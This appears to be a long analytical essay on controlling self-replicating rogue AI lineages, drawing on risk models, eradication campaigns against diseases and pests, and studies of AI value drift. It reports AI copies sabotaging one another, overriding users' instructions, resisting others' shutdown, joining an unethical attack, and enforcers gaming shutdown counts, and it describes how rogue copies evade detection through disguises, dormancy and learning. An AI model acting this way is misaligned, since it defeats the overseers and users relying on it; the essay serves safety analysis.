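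If the yearly risk falls too slowly, a rogue lineage will still almost certainly become established eventually. Suppose the risk falls to half its starting level after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on. The chance of having avoided an established lineage is still about 50 per cent after 10,000 years, but it eventually approaches zero because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

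The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to all threats to humanity's long-term potential. *what is existential security* quotes an example from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity would last another 100 centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord thinks lowering the risk every century may be easier than it seems, because knowledge and institutions built now can reduce risks in many later centuries.

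The *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think current risk is high need this hypothesis if they also think that reducing it is enormously valuable. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, then adds a tenth of a century to that expected future.

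The same cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent per century. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the safe period. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets would reduce the risk enough, or soon enough. For example, colonies on Mars would help against asteroids but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

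In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, so the paper does not refute proposals such as enforcer AI. But Thorstad's two conditions still apply: the dangerous period must be short, and the later risk must be very low. One objection to the argument from economic growth is that more spending on safety may require new technology that brings its own danger. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth. The same objection applies to enforcer AI, which could be turned against people.

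*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some risks come from a single transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if humanity survives that, the risk may not continue. The essay also considers it reasonable to put a 5 or 10 per cent chance on something securing humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors. Its author admits this estimate is subjective.

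Self-replicating AI does not fit the single-transition picture well, because people can keep starting new lineages from open-weight models that nobody can recall. The danger would pass only if defences improved enough that those lineages no longer had a realistic chance of getting through, and if newer open models did not bring the danger back.

### Failures that come together

The cumulative-risk formula assumes that each lineage succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is unlikely if most enforcers run the same model, since a disguise that fools one enforcer would fool the others.

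Shared failures make disasters rarer but larger. If 100 lineages appear each year and *p* is 1 in 1,000, an average of five become established in 50 years. If they succeed independently, the chance that none becomes established in that time is under 1 per cent. If each blind spot instead lets ten through together, a batch gets through once a century on average, and the chance of none in 50 years is 61 per cent. But when a batch does get through, enforcers have to deal with ten established lineages using detectors that have just failed.

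In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that oversight of extremely powerful AI would have to be nearly perfect for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. They also point out that most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. This is a serious problem when a system needs only one opening to destroy humanity, but less so with a slow lineage, which enforcers can miss at first and still remove later.

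Rogue copies share weaknesses too. If a whole lineage depends on one disguise and enforcers have a 1 per cent chance of seeing through it each day, the disguise has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a year. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents on long tasks, where an agent that must complete every step, with the same independent chance of failing at each, has a success rate that falls exponentially with the length of the task. A lineage can avoid this compounding risk only if its copies use different disguises, so that discovering one does not expose the rest.

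### Copies that wait and lineages that learn

Dormant copies are hard to find because a stored file uses no computing power and sends no traffic. In the model, they act as a delayed supply of founders. If 5,000 stored copies each had a 1 per cent chance of starting up in a given year, they would add about 50 founders a year, and the average number running would rise from 14 to about 21. Enforcers could cope with that but could never safely stop. It would be worse if all 5,000 started on the same day and worked together, because a group that size might be above the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

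Learning is a bigger threat to the reassuring result about control. The 100 founders in that example produce about 500 new copies a year, and any of them could change. Suppose 1 new copy in 100,000 hides so well that enforcers remove its descendants at only 0.05 a day. Half of such variants would become established, so *p* would be 1 in 40,000, and the chance that no lineage becomes established in 50 years would be 88 per cent. If enforcers removed ordinary copies at 0.20 a day instead of 0.12, the founders would produce only 100 new copies a year, and that chance would rise to about 98 per cent. Faster removal therefore helps even when every ordinary lineage is already certain to die out.

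Selection can also make safety tests misleading. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that a population that is safe on average can become unsafe as riskier variants spread. The paper also argues that to show evolution, researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. The replication experiments of 2026 did not show this.

Lineages that redesign themselves may also get worse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that a lineage's long-run success depends not only on how fast its current version spreads but also on how well its descendants can design successful successors. Without added assumptions, the ability to reproduce need not improve and can fall to zero. But if that ability has an upper limit and every AI has some chance of making a "locked", or exact, copy of itself, the ability converges to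 the highest level the lineage can reach. Ordinary digital copying makes exact copies easy, so a rogue lineage could probably keep its improvements.

Direct evidence of how agents respond to being removed would help answer this question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed. Researchers could extend this test over many generations to see whether the survivors become harder to remove.

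Defenders also learn, since they can examine a copy they remove to find which security hole it used. Suppose 100 lineages arise each year, and each one's chance of becoming established, *p*, starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every decade. The chance that none ever becomes established is then 24 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent over just 50 years if *p* stays constant. But if the number of new lineages doubles every decade, that cancels the improvement, so defenders have to reduce *p* faster than the number of attempts grows.

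Accidents might speed up that learning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which made new reactors much harder to build in the United States. They doubt that such lessons last, since none of their examples has influenced technology for a thousand years. Safety can also lead to danger, because researchers keep making AI systems more powerful while the systems seem safe.

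### Would one established lineage be a catastrophe?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that reliable replication could mean a permanent loss of human control, because shutting down servers would no longer work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting an existential catastrophe must also explain why people's safeguards and attempts to recover would fail.

A lineage that becomes established can still stay small because it runs out of vulnerable devices. Suppose there are two million such devices, and the copying rate falls in proportion to the share already infected. With an initial copying rate of *b* = 0.10 and a removal rate of *d* = 0.08, the lineage levels off at 400,000 devices, which together have the computing power of no more than eight H100s. If enforcers then raised the removal rate to 0.12, they could cut the lineage to about ten copies in 16 months.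 Recovery would take longer if the last copies were on devices whose owners would not clean them, but enforcers could still reverse the lineage's spread.

For systems like this, the cumulative-risk formula needs another factor, the chance *c* that an established lineage causes a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*rpcT*). With 100 lineages a year, *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *c* at 1 in 100, that chance is 95 per cent over 50 years, even though about five lineages become established. Making society harder to damage can therefore help as much as catching more lineages early.

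If one established lineage would probably be a catastrophe, *c* is close to 1 and policing after release is a poor main defence. Prevention matters most because it reduces the number of lineages that start. *Evolutionary AI Control* proposes that developers specify before deployment who may copy a model, what its successors inherit and what resources they may acquire. Crawley and Tanaka suggest gradually increasing the size of agent groups, measuring how their hacking ability changes and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. Neither measure stops someone from deliberately releasing a replicator built on an open-weight model, so governments would also have to consider limiting which models developers may publish.

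If an established lineage would be only a lasting nuisance, defenders can accept some failures and focus on removing copies faster than new ones are made. Drastic measures such as shutting down the internet would then do more harm than the lineage. But nuisances can add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with a gradual build-up of damage that weakens society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Constant fraud and repeated attacks on hospitals or power companies could contribute to that build-up.

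A rogue lineage that starts as a nuisance can also become more capable. Anestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* outlines a timeline in which rogue replication begins while the AIs are still too weak to be a major threat, and a much more capable system escapes later. A real lineage could improve without a new escape, because its surviving copies could download better open-weight models that fit their hardware as these were published. A lineage that is safe to tolerate for a year might therefore become dangerous if enforcers left it running for ten.

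## What do campaigns against diseases and invasive species show?

People have eradicated two infectious diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle, and have cleared rats, goats and other invasive animals from hundreds of islands. These campaigns worked because defenders could reach every target and keep new ones out. Defenders can do neither against rogue AI built on open-weight models, so a more realistic aim is to clear it from well-run networks and hold it at a low level elsewhere.

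### What eradication requires

In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle reported that a 1997 workshop placed elimination as a goal between control and eradication. Eliminating an infection means reducing it to zero in one region, where people must still stop it from returning. After eradication, that work can end. Extinction would mean the germ no longer existed even in laboratories, and Dowdle knew of no example.

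The workshop looked for three signs that people could eradicate a disease: they have an effective way to interrupt its spread, they have a practical test for infections that can spread, and the germ depends on humans, meaning it lives in no other vertebrate and doesn't multiply in the environment. In 1993, an international task force assessed more than 80 diseases and judged only six eradicable.

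For pests, Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, give six criteria, which date from the 1990s.

1. Hunters remove animals faster than they multiply, at every population density.
2. No animals enter from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk.
4. People can detect the animals when few are left.
5. Eradication is worth more than continuing control, after discounting future benefits.
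6. Politics and public opinion allow it.

An attempt that fails any of the first three will fail altogether. The other three determine whether eradication is a better choice than control.

The first criterion is much harder to meet because it must hold at every population density. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, hunters took 12 years to remove the feral goats. The survivors of each year's cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. As the goats became rarer, the vegetation grew back, which made hunting harder and gave the remaining goats more food. Their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to kill twice as large a share each year to keep numbers falling. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days.

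The earlier birth-and-removal model of rogue lineages assumed a constant removal rate, but the rate for Raoul's hunters varied. Suppose rogue copies multiply at 0.10 a day, and enforcers remove them at 0.12 a day when copies are common but only 0.08 when copies are rare. The population will shrink until the removal rate falls to 0.10, then stay at that size.

Hunters can sometimes get round this by changing methods. Goats are sociable, so a goat with a radio collar will lead hunters to the last survivors. This doesn't work with feral pigs, which are less sociable. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes that a single bait drop can clear rodents, whereas clearing hoofed animals usually takes several rounds of hunting, often with a different method for the last few.

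### How often campaigns succeed

The best record comes from islands. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands and found a success rate of 88 per cent. That rate excludes attempts with no clear outcome and 167 after which the animals came back. Counting those 167 as failures lowers it to 78 per cent. People also report failures less often than successes, so the true rate may be lower still.

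Success rates for insects, plants and plant diseases depend even more on what counts as a failure. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) examined 173 campaigns and found that about half had succeeded, but it counted every unfinished campaign as a failure. Among 672 campaigns against insects and related animals between 1890 and 2010, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were unfinished or had no known result.

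| Targets | What counts as failure | Campaigns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates on islands | Failed removals only | 1,227 | 88 per cent |
| Vertebrates on islands | Failed removals and later returns | 1,394 | 78 per cent |
| Insects and related animals | Failed campaigns only | 505 | 78 per cent |
| Insects and related animals | Failed, unfinished and unknown | 672 | 59 per cent |
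| Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | Failed and unfinished | 173 | 51 per cent |

The size of the infested area matters in nearly all of this evidence. In Pluess and colleagues' data, campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for larger ones. Half of the successful rat eradications on islands covered about 10 hectares or less. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

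The evidence on speed is less consistent. For the larger infestations, Pluess and colleagues found that 47 per cent of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months, compared with 15 per cent of those that began later. That study searched 29 possible factors for the most informative cut-off points, so the exact thresholds are not very reliable. In an earlier analysis by Pluess of 136 campaigns, only the size of the infestation had a significant effect. Acting early may help mainly because the infestation is still small.

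The insect campaigns were also more likely to succeed when the species was easy to detect, which generally meant that people had sensitive traps for it. The odds of success were about eight times as high for these species as for those that were hard to detect.

Attempts to eradicate mice have the lowest success rate of any group in the island data, 73 per cent. In 2021, a £9 million operation used helicopters to drop poisoned bait across Gough, a British island of about 65 square kilometres in the South Atlantic where mice eat seabird chicks alive. Seabirds had a much better breeding season afterwards, but in December a camera filmed a living mouse, and the mouse population recovered. Eradication fails if even two mice survive and can breed. Bomford and O'Brien quote a New Zealand ecologist's warning that an eradication campaign "that kills 99% of the population is a failure". The same result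 could be a success for a control programme, which would have to drop bait again and would not spend its whole budget on one attempt.

### Smallpox, polio and Guinea worm

Smallpox had almost every trait that makes a disease easier to eradicate. The virus infected only humans, and nearly everybody who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture. Survivors were immune, usually for life.

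Health workers first planned to fight smallpox by vaccinating whole populations. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so it tracked down cases and vaccinated the people around them. This *ring vaccination* stopped outbreaks with far fewer doses, and other countries adopted it. It worked because smallpox developed slowly. People usually fell ill nearly two weeks after exposure, and vaccination within about three days of exposure generally prevented the illness or made it milder. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

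Enforcers could copy this by patching the machines that an infected machine is most likely to attack next. They would have days to do so if the lineage doubled every three days, but less than an hour if it spread as fast as in Palisade's simulation. They would also need an obvious sign of infection, like the rash, to know where to start.

Most people infected with polio show no such sign. Only about 1 infection in 200 causes lasting paralysis, so a chain of 200 infections has a 37 per cent chance of paralysing nobody. By the time doctors see one paralysed child, the virus may have spread to several towns. Campaigners therefore also test sewage, which reveals silent infections but not who has them. The global campaign began in 1988, when polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year, and aimed to finish by 2000. In 2024 the wild virus still paralysed 99 people in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

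The oral polio vaccine has itself caused outbreaks. It contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children pass on. This can immunise their neighbours, but where few children are protected, the virus may circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. In 2016, health authorities removed the type 2 strain from the routine oral vaccine because wild type 2 had disappeared. Strains descended from earlier doses were still circulating, and a growing number of children had no immunity to type 2. Health workers fought the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, which started some new outbreaks. Vaccine-derived type 2 strains have paralysed more than 3,000 people since the 2016 change.

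Defensive programs that copy themselves, as Welchia did, carry a similar risk. Ordinary software patches don't, because they don't spread between machines. The polio campaign accepted the risk because the oral vaccine was cheap, easy to give and good at stopping transmission. Defenders facing a fast worm might be tempted to use self-spreading software for much the same reasons.

Guinea worm shows what can happen when defenders are wrong about where their target lives. People catch the worm by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying its larvae. About a year later, the worm emerges through the skin, and if the patient wades into a pond to relieve the pain, the worm releases new larvae. There is no vaccine or drug that cures it, so volunteers taught people to filter their water and keep patients out of ponds. This reduced cases from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s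 to 15 in 2024.

The plan assumed that the worm needed humans. Chad had reported no human cases for about ten years when some appeared in 2010, and in 2012 health workers began finding infected dogs, which probably caught the worm by eating fish or frogs. By 2019 they were finding nearly 2,000 infected dogs a year. Villagers started tying up infected dogs and burying fish waste, and by 2024 the number of infected animals there had fallen to about 300. This supports Dowdle's view that a reservoir need not prevent eradication if people have tools that work against it. But finding the dogs so late added many years to the campaign. Enforcers who searched for rogue AI only on computers and television boxes might similarly overlook copies on office printers or in a forgotten cloud account.

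### Screwworm and the cost of a barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. The campaign against it used a method that becomes more effective as the flies become rarer. Workers breed huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she has no offspring.

Suppose a region has *N* wild males and as many females, and the population would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. If workers release *S* sterile males, and females choose among all the males at random, the next generation will contain

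5*N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

flies of each sex. The population shrinks only if *S* is more than four times *N*. With a million wild males and 9 million sterile ones released each generation, it falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then it disappears. Each release works better than the one before because the same 9 million males face fewer rivals. With only 3 million sterile males, the population instead rises to 1.25 million, then 1.8 million, and keeps growing. A third of the necessary flies therefore does not produce a third of the result.

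The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966 (Gibbs 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). In Dowdle's terms this was elimination, because the fly still lived to the south. Outbreaks continued into the early 1980s. The United States and its partners then pushed the fly back through Mexico and Central America. Since the mid-2000s, they had kept it out by constantly releasing sterile flies over the jungle at Panama's border with Colombia. A short barrier there cost much less than defending all of Texas.

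But the defenders also gave up capacity they no longer seemed to need. A plant in southern Mexico bred about 500 million flies a week at its peak, but it closed once the barrier had moved south. The remaining plant, in Panama, could make about 100 million a week. In 2023, cases in Panama rose from a few dozen a year to thousands. Illegal cattle shipments helped the fly spread north through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026, those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to Gibbs.

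The first case of the current US outbreak of New World screwworm came on 3 June 2026. Later that month, politicians of both parties agreed that the country was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum 2026, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*). Confirmed animal cases reached 116 by 6 November and 128 by 12 November (Kite 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). The shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response at the end of November (Davies 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). By then Texas, New Mexico and Arizona all had cases and restrictions on moving livestock (Scott 2026, *More New World screwworm cases are detected*).

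Funders of a standing enforcement force would face the same temptation to cut back, because its budget would look most wasteful when rogue AI was rarest. Rebuilding the force could then take longer than an outbreak. Developers could switch chips from other work to enforcement within days, which is an advantage over fly factories, but trained staff, legal agreements and access to other people's networks would take longer to restore.

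Enforcers might also adapt the sterile-fly method. If rogue copies seek one another out to share information or work together, enforcers could flood their meeting places with fake copies. As real copies became rarer, fakes would make up a larger share of the copies they met. This would fail against copies that work alone or can verify one another.

### Rogue AI against the six criteria

The answers depend on where a lineage runs. A well-run cloud company's network resembles a greenhouse in that it has one owner, who can reach every part of it and loses money if the infestation stays. Pluess and colleagues found that 92 per cent of campaigns in greenhouses succeeded. Household devices around the world are more like open country because they have many owners.

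| Criterion | Well-run cloud network | Household devices worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Removal faster than growth at every density | Probably met | Unknown |
| No re-entry | Unmet | Unmet |
| Every copy able to reproduce is at risk | Probably met | Unmet |
| Detection when few copies are left | Unknown | Unmet |
| Eradication worth more than control | Unknown | Unknown |
| Political and public support | Probably met | Unknown |

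Removal can be fast enough in the cloud, where a company can stop all of a rogue customer's copies at once. On household devices, past clean-ups were much too slow, but nobody has yet tried one with capable AI. The first criterion also requires that enforcers not slow down as copies become rare. Fixing a security hole meets that requirement because it protects a machine however many copies remain. Hunting for individual copies is likely to slow down as they become rare, as hunting goats did.

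The second criterion is clearly not met, because anyone can download an open-weight model and start a new lineage. In California, 15 of 27 successful insect eradications were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly, which kept coming back. Bomford and O'Brien doubt that eradication is worth its high cost when a pest can return like this. A cloud company could at least guard against new arrivals by checking new customers, but it would have to keep doing so. One Australian nature reserve spent $18,000 clearing its foxes and then about $16,000 a year keeping others out.

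Copies on household devices are out of reach if the owners will not clean the devices or their governments will not help. Dormant copies are harder still to deal with. The criterion covers animals that could breed later as well as those breeding now, so dormant copies count too, and nobody can secure every stored hard drive the way Chad's villagers could tie up their dogs.

Defenders have done badly at detection so far, even on their own networks, and a lineage down to its last few copies would leave far fewer signs than OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Internet providers could imitate sewage testing by sampling traffic for patterns typical of rogue copies, without examining each customer, but millions of people use the same open-weight models legitimately. Without a way to detect the last copies, enforcers could not tell whether they had eliminated the lineage.

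Whether eradication would be worthwhile depends on how dangerous a surviving lineage is and how much people value the distant future. In one of Bomford and O'Brien's examples, an eradication campaign costs $16 per hectare each year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 per hectare each year for ever. If future money counts as much as present money, the campaign pays for itself within 30 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the benefits are worth at most $80 today, less than the costs of about $98. A lineage that might grow into a catastrophe would justify spending much more, if eradication was possible.

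The same calculation should include harm to bystanders. The trappers who eradicated muskrats in Britain caught seven other animals for each muskrat. Their catch included otters and thousands of water voles, and ecologists later suggested that nobody would accept this today. Enforcers who relied on the detector in the earlier base-rate example would catch far more bystanders for each rogue AI.

Public support could be strong after a frightening attack and weak a few years later. Eradication campaigns need laws that let officials onto private land, just as enforcers would need access to private devices. Some people will work against these campaigns. In Australia, recreational hunters probably released goats so they could hunt them, and enthusiasts might similarly restart rogue agents. Cooperation within a coalition is also hard to judge. When Pluess and colleagues asked campaign staff about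 coordination, 120 of 148 said it worked well, although about half the campaigns in the study had not succeeded.

Since the second and third criteria are both essential, a worldwide eradication campaign would fail under present conditions. A company could plausibly eliminate rogue AI inside a cloud network, with permanent checks at the network's border. For devices that nobody maintains, the aim would have to be control.

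### Where the comparison breaks down

Goats learned to avoid hunters through experience, but a capable AI could prepare for methods it had never met. It could read published accounts of enforcers' methods, test disguises against copies of their software, and stay quiet until the enforcers' budget shrank. Screwworms cannot learn of a shortage of sterile flies and plan around it. Success rates from past campaigns are therefore probably too optimistic for any AI lineage that can plan well, though much less so for one running on a small, slow model.

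Pests are easier to contain when they don't travel far. Bomford and O'Brien cite a comparison of campaigns in Britain, where trappers eradicated muskrats and coypus but not mink. Mink breed more slowly than the other two but travel much further. An AI worm can reach another continent as easily as the house next door, so enforcers would have to base a containment zone on which machines share the same weakness, not on where they are.

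Smallpox could also return from storage, since two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus. Around 2016, Canadian researchers rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, which took a skilled team and a laboratory. Restarting a rogue AI from a saved file is easier because it takes only a suitable computer and a few commands, and there is no way to count the saved files.

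Other differences help defenders. Health workers had to vaccinate people against smallpox one at a time, but a software maker can send a fix to every machine of one kind at once, including machines that no enforcer knows are infected. Where updates install automatically, most of those machines could be safe within days. Defenders can also run a captured copy thousands of times in a sealed laboratory to learn how it reacts to each countermeasure, whereas epidemiologists can't rerun an outbreak.

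This ability to change every machine at once is also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Software makers can limit such damage by sending an update to a small group of machines first, but during an outbreak the worm keeps spreading while they test.

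## Would the enforcers keep their values?

Enforcers that start out aligned might not stay aligned. Experiments since 2025 have found that AI models can pick up traits from training data that shows no sign of those traits, and that copies of one model sabotage one another when their instructions conflict. Many models also try to stop people from shutting down other models. Nobody has run a population of enforcers for years to see whether its values change, so the best evidence comes from these small experiments and from the biology of policing.

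*Value drift* is a gradual change in the goals that a system, or a population of systems, acts on. Enforcer AI could drift if developers train new enforcers on what older ones wrote, or keep the enforcers that score best or defend their budgets best. Rogue AI could also influence the enforcers that pursue it. A flaw that every copy has from the start isn't strictly drift, but in the wrong situation it could make the whole population suddenly act as if its values had changed.

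### Retraining on other models' work

Rogue AI would keep changing, so developers would have to keep retraining enforcers to recognise it. The most plentiful training data would be records of earlier enforcers at work.

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one model's output can carry hidden traits to another, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then trained a "student", another copy of the same original model, on them. Students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano then named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time.

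Inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher with a trait from ordinary numbers. It scored 0.53, while guessing would score 0.5.

Their replication confirmed the effect, but it was uneven. A Qwen student whose teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump mentioned Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher. But for some animals, training that should have made students favour the animal made them favour it less, and Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect.

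Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA retrains a model by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. It also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in testing as in training. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers with those instructions and in 13 per cent without them, not far above the untrained model's 9 per cent. Developers might therefore avoid most subliminal learning by retraining enforcers fully, though LoRA would be tempting for a system that needed an update every week because it takes less computing power.

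Repeated retraining seems to weaken a hidden trait, but slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 56 per cent and the tenth in 21 per cent. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the teachers' data passed the filter unusually well, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

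Over the last five steps, each student kept about 93 per cent of its predecessor's rate. If enforcers with a hidden trait were about 8 per cent more likely to be chosen for copying in each generation, selection could roughly cancel that loss, and a trait introduced by retraining would persist.

A safety test can miss such a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed traces of the trait on every question. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own. Testing new enforcers only for flaws already found in the old ones could therefore give false reassurance.

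The other discovery of 2025, *emergent misalignment*, is more worrying for enforcers because it concerns the content of their work. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, up from none before. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice.

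Enforcers' records would be full of break-ins, deletions and deception. But in one of the control experiments, models trained on insecure code stayed well behaved when the request said the code was for teaching. Training on records that include the warrant or the owner's permission might be similarly harmless, though this is a guess.

Mixing good data with bad does not reliably prevent misalignment and can make it worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating that all came with an instruction to care only about passing the test. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 7 per cent. When the researchers added honest examples without the instruction, so that only a fifth of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16 per cent when the instruction appeared. Adding the honest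 examples had led the model to associate misbehaviour with the instruction. Developers would therefore have to check the whole mixture, because each set of data can look harmless by itself.

### Selection for scores and budgets

Suppose developers copy enforcers' settings and notes each week in proportion to how many rogue agents each enforcer reports shutting down. Suppose also that an enforcer reports 20 per cent more shutdowns if it shuts down doubtful cases without checking them. If 1 per cent of enforcers do this at first, about half will be doing it after 25 weeks.

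Developers could check a random 5 per cent of shutdowns and deduct points for the wrongful ones. But they would catch only about one wrongful shutdown in 20, so if an enforcer earned one point per shutdown, each deduction would have to exceed 20 points for wrongful shutdowns to lower its score on average.

Rewarding removals can also encourage enforcers to leave some rogue AIs running. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and people began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. If enforcement budgets followed the number of rogue AIs in each region, units that cleared their regions would lose chips they could have kept by leaving a few copies running. It would be better for inspectors to hide harmless dummy copies and measure how many each unit finds, because they would know how many there were. Even that could favour enforcers that can tell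 dummies from real rogue AIs, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise test inputs.

### Influence from the AI they pursue

Enforcers have to read a rogue AI's messages, notes and code, which gives the rogue AI a chance to mislead them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) tested how well the company's models cope with a liar. In each trial, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. As that rate increased across trials, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

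Enforcers would be warned that a rogue AI might lie, whereas the agents had no warning that a scout might. But a capable rogue AI could tailor its lies to each enforcer, while the scouts followed a script.

A rogue copy could also appeal to the enforcers for sympathy. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs that five models took other models' welfare into account. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most signs, and more of them when the other model expressed distress. A rogue copy might therefore gain time by pleading, whether or not it could suffer.

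Enforcers could also draw one another into wrongdoing. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack on Hugging Face joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical. They were generally inclined to help their peers. If enforcers were too, a rogue AI might need to win over only a few of them.

Training enforcers on data from captured rogue AI is also risky. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), hidden traits pass through training data most consistently between models with a common origin, though they can also pass between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. Many rogue lineages would run popular open-weight models, so developers have a reason to build enforcers on other models.

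### Conflict, conformity and collusion

In the main experiment in Anthropic's study, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Within the four hours of each trial, copies of every model tested came to treat one another as deliberate obstructors. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Although their assignment was ordinary programming, some of the sabotage software they wrote consisted of small programs that copied themselves.

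Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Mythos 5's copies reached a truce in 98 per cent of them. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing the others out or did not end at all. In some episodes, all but one copy gave up. When copies reached a truce, they had often worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

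The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look safer than it was. Mythos-class models often shut the others out first and negotiated afterwards, so the harm came before the truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5's copies settled the conflict with a contest they designed, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Making peace was sensible, but the humans had not agreed to the terms. One copy proposed criteria that looked neutral but favoured its own side.

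Enforcers would meet similar conflicts. One agency's enforcer might leave a hijacked server running to trace the rest of the lineage while another agency's enforcer tried to clean it. Each would look to the other like a rogue AI getting in the way. A shared register of operations would prevent many of these clashes. But if 1,000 clashes still occurred each day and 2 per cent of them failed to end in a truce, 20 a day would go unresolved.

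Dividing up the territory would also help, but the enforcers might then cooperate less. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly because they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 shared files widely and still completed most of its work. Enforcers that kept strictly to their own networks could leave gaps between them for a rogue lineage to use.

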